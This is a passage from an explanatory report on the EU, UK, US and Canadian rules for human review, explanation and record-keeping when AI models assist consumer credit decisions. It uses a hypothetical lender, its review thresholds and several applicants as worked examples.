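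It is less settled how far the same reasoning applies when the model and the reviewer belong to one company. Without offering a legal interpretation, the EDPS advises organisations whose operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations to presume "automation by default" and provide the oversight that a fully automated system would need. British law now addresses the point directly. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it.

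Applicants' right to human intervention takes up review time. Suppose 2,000 of the lender's 8,500 unreviewed outputs are refusals, and one in ten of the refused applicants asks for human intervention. At 20 minutes each, those 200 requests would take 67 of the officers' 500 hours a month. The lender would have to hire staff or cut its triggered reviews from 1,500 to 1,300, so it should estimate the number of requests before it sets the threshold.

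### The procedure and principles actually applied

People subject to automated decisions can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15 of the GDPR. The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her credit too low.

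The Court ruled that she could require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

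That suggestion resembles a counterfactual explanation. The lender could tell the teaching assistant that she would have qualified with a debt-to-income ratio of 24% instead of 41%. This would be true and easy to follow, but it would omit the other woman's missed payment. The lender should therefore also show the teaching assistant the important data it used.

The words "actually applied" effectively make faithfulness a legal requirement. Plausible reasons made up by a language model wouldn't meet it, however clear they were. SHAP's output is closer to the real calculation, but a list of 20 contributions could fail to be intelligible enough. The lender probably needs a short explanation that it has checked against the model and tested with applicants.

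Companies often refuse to explain a score because its formula is a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. National law can't automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved. A lender that buys a model should therefore make sure its contract with the supplier gives it access to this information.

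### Human intervention in consumer credit

The consumer credit directive (Directive (EU) 2023/2225) gives loan applicants a stronger right. Article 18 applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, even if that processing isn't the only basis for the decision. An officer's review therefore doesn't remove the right.

The applicant can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The applicant can also ask for a chance to express a view and for a review of both the assessment and the loan decision. When the lender refuses an application after automated processing, it must tell the applicant about the right to a human assessment and how to contest the decision.

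The directive doesn't specify how long the review should take or whether a second officer must do it. An officer who has already approved the refusal of the teaching assistant's application may reach the same decision again, especially if she sees the same screen. The lender would do better to give the file to another officer, along with anything the applicant has added.

The directive covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, but not mortgages or business loans. The electrician could use these rights if he was borrowing for a kitchen, but not for a work van, unless national law goes further. Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it may matter most for sole traders like him who borrow for their business. They fall within the Act because it covers systems that assess the creditworthiness of "natural persons", which includes sole traders.

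### What the EDPS and Spain's AI supervisor advise

A lender that follows all these rules still has to design the review itself. Much of the EDPS's 2025 paper covers assumptions that can make a design fail. The EDPS doubts that systems hand over unusual cases on their own and that explanations always improve oversight. It also questions whether operators know when to intervene, have the authority to do so and are in a fit state to take over.

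Advisers using Poland's former system for sorting job seekers had formal authority to override its classifications, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. The EDPS also cites a study of recruitment and lending by the EU's Joint Research Centre, with 1,400 professionals. Participants who received recommendations from a system designed to be fair were no more likely to follow them than those who received unfair ones. Staff tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. The lender therefore has reason to test whether its officers correct unfair refusals and to check what it pays bonuses for.

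The EDPS gives more specific advice on confidence scores than the AI Act does. It says systems should provide them, and where staff can review only a sample of outputs, it recommends sampling more heavily in high-risk or low-confidence situations. It doesn't set a score below which review should begin. It also recommends that training include examples of the system's failures, and it describes how airport scanners insert fictional threats at unpredictable moments to keep screeners attentive, which is also the purpose of the lender's planted errors.

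A guide to Article 14 from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), recommends a "forced error mode" to test whether users trust a system too much. The guide isn't legally binding, and AESIA plans to update it for the July amendments. To help people interpret outputs, it recommends three measures, which don't include confidence scores: explaining the system from the general to the particular, adapting the language to the reader, and using counterfactuals.

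One of AESIA's examples is a system that grants social aid. The officials in charge should learn how accurately it has been predicting need and whether it treats similar families alike. A family refused aid should learn why, and under what conditions it would qualify. The accuracy figures are averages, so they wouldn't show officials which family's case to review first.

AESIA also mentions prEN 18229-1, a European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight that was still in development when AESIA revised the guide in December 2025. Until the standard is final, neither guide gives the lender a pass-or-fail test.

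### What financial regulators expect

The FCA introduced no new rules with its October 2026 examples. According to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, it expects firms to apply existing rules, such as the duty to deliver good outcomes for consumers, in proportion to the risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) notes that the examples also cover bought-in AI and tools that only support staff decisions. The lender therefore can't avoid them by calling its model's output a recommendation.

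The FCA cares more about whether consumers understand an explanation than about its technical detail. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports that the FCA accepts that firms can't always explain a complex system technically, but wants consumers to know what role AI plays, what its limits are and what they can do if something goes wrong. The FCA also criticises firms that explain how a model works without showing that it produces good outcomes. This position fits the results of the FCA's credit experiment.

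The FCA also describes firms that introduced AI before deciding who would handle problems, leaving staff with no clear way to escalate them. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* lists "escalation triggers" among the FCA's expectations. Of everything these regulators expect, this is the closest to the lender's review threshold, though the firm chooses the trigger.

US law is the most precise about local explanations. Under Regulation B, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score isn't specific enough. The lender must give the real reason even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repayment, so a lender that refused the nurse because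 of her house moves would have to tell her so. The official commentary sets no maximum number of reasons but advises that giving more than four is unlikely to help.

The commentary accepts more than one way to choose the reasons from a scoring system. A lender can compare the applicant with everyone who applied or with those who barely qualified, and report the factors on which she did worst. The two methods can rank the reasons differently. Compared with all applicants, the teaching assistant's missed payment adds 11 points of risk and her debt adds 9, so the missed payment comes first. If those who barely qualified average 5 points for missed payments and 1 for debt, she is 6 points worse than them on payments and 8 points worse on debt, so debt comes first. Both lists are defensible, which is another reason for a lender to choose its method in advance.

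Regulation B doesn't require a person to review a credit refusal. Canada's E-23, which takes effect on 1 May 2027, calls for financial institutions to keep records of their models, rate each one's risk and apply stricter controls to riskier ones. A credit model that acts with little human involvement would tend to get a higher risk rating. The institution decides what level of explanation and performance is acceptable.

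### Doubts about the human in the loop

Some senior officials doubt that financial firms can rely on human review as AI spreads. In May 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, considered it more important for firms to retain overall accountability.

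Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden told a European Central Bank forum that it is "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a human in the loop for every action of an AI agent, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. She was talking about software that carries out chains of purchases or trades, where waiting for approval could defeat the purpose, whereas a loan application can usually wait a day for an officer.

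Ruta Merkeviciute of the European Banking Authority told reporters that people should check AI credit assessments at numerous points in the process, not only at the end. Her colleague Alain Otaegui accepted a high degree of automation for identity checks and fraud detection, with "some minimum level of human on the loop", according to The Business Times' *Bank CEOs’ AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs*.

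The two positions are compatible if accountability means more than naming a responsible manager. The lender already decides 8,500 applications without human review. A manager can be accountable for those decisions only if she knows from random checks roughly how many are wrong, and can change the threshold or stop the model.

### What the lender would have to document

Suppose the lender uses its bought-in model for consumer loans in Ireland after December 2027, and the transitional exemption doesn't apply. It would need at least these records:

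| Record | Contents | Main source of the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's instructions | Purpose, tested accuracy, known limits and oversight measures | AI Act, Articles 13 and 26 |
| Oversight plan | Who reviews, their training and authority, and how they override or stop the model | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | How the lender uses the model, whom it affects, the risks, human oversight and complaints | AI Act, Article 27 |
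| Data protection impact assessment | Risks to applicants and measures to reduce them, including where a person takes part | GDPR, Article 35 |
| Grounds for automation | Which exception allows decisions without a reviewer | GDPR, Article 22 |
| Credit assessment procedure | How the lender assesses applications, and the information it used | Consumer credit directive |
| Notices and requests | What applicants learned about the AI and their rights, what they asked for and what the lender answered | All three laws |
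| Logs and monitoring | The system's logs, its performance, and any incidents or suspensions | AI Act, Article 26 |

If EU financial law already regulates a bank's internal governance, the bank meets the AI Act's basic monitoring duty by complying with those rules, and it keeps the logs with its other financial records. A lender outside those rules would need separate arrangements. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns against treating compliance as "the vendor's job", because a lender has to show how it used and monitored each system, kept logs and escalated problems. The supplier's manual can't show, for example, whether the lender's officers had 20 minutes per file.

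None of these duties mentions a review threshold, but the lender could hardly describe its oversight without one. The plan should state why the threshold is 80%, how the lender tested the scores, what mistakes and reviews cost, and how well officers caught planted errors. It should also record that about 550 wrong outputs a month go out without a review. A regulator or a refused applicant might use that figure against the lender, but a lender that never measured it would struggle to argue that its oversight suits the risk.

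The record for one application can be short. For the electrician, borrowing for a kitchen, it might read:

> Model version 3.2 recommended refusing the loan with 62% confidence, which triggered a review because the score was below 80%. The officer's screen listed a short trading history and a high card balance as the main reasons. The officer requested recent accounts and a copy of the applicant's new two-year contract. She approved the loan after 24 minutes because the contract covers the repayments. The confirmation told the applicant that the lender had used an AI system.

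With this record, the lender can later check whether the trigger, the reasons or the officer made the difference. Six months, the minimum for logs under Article 26, would be too short for this, because a borrower may default after two years. But the GDPR forbids keeping personal data for longer than necessary. The lender therefore has to choose a period and justify it. It might keep full records until it can compare decisions with repayments, then remove the applicants' identities.
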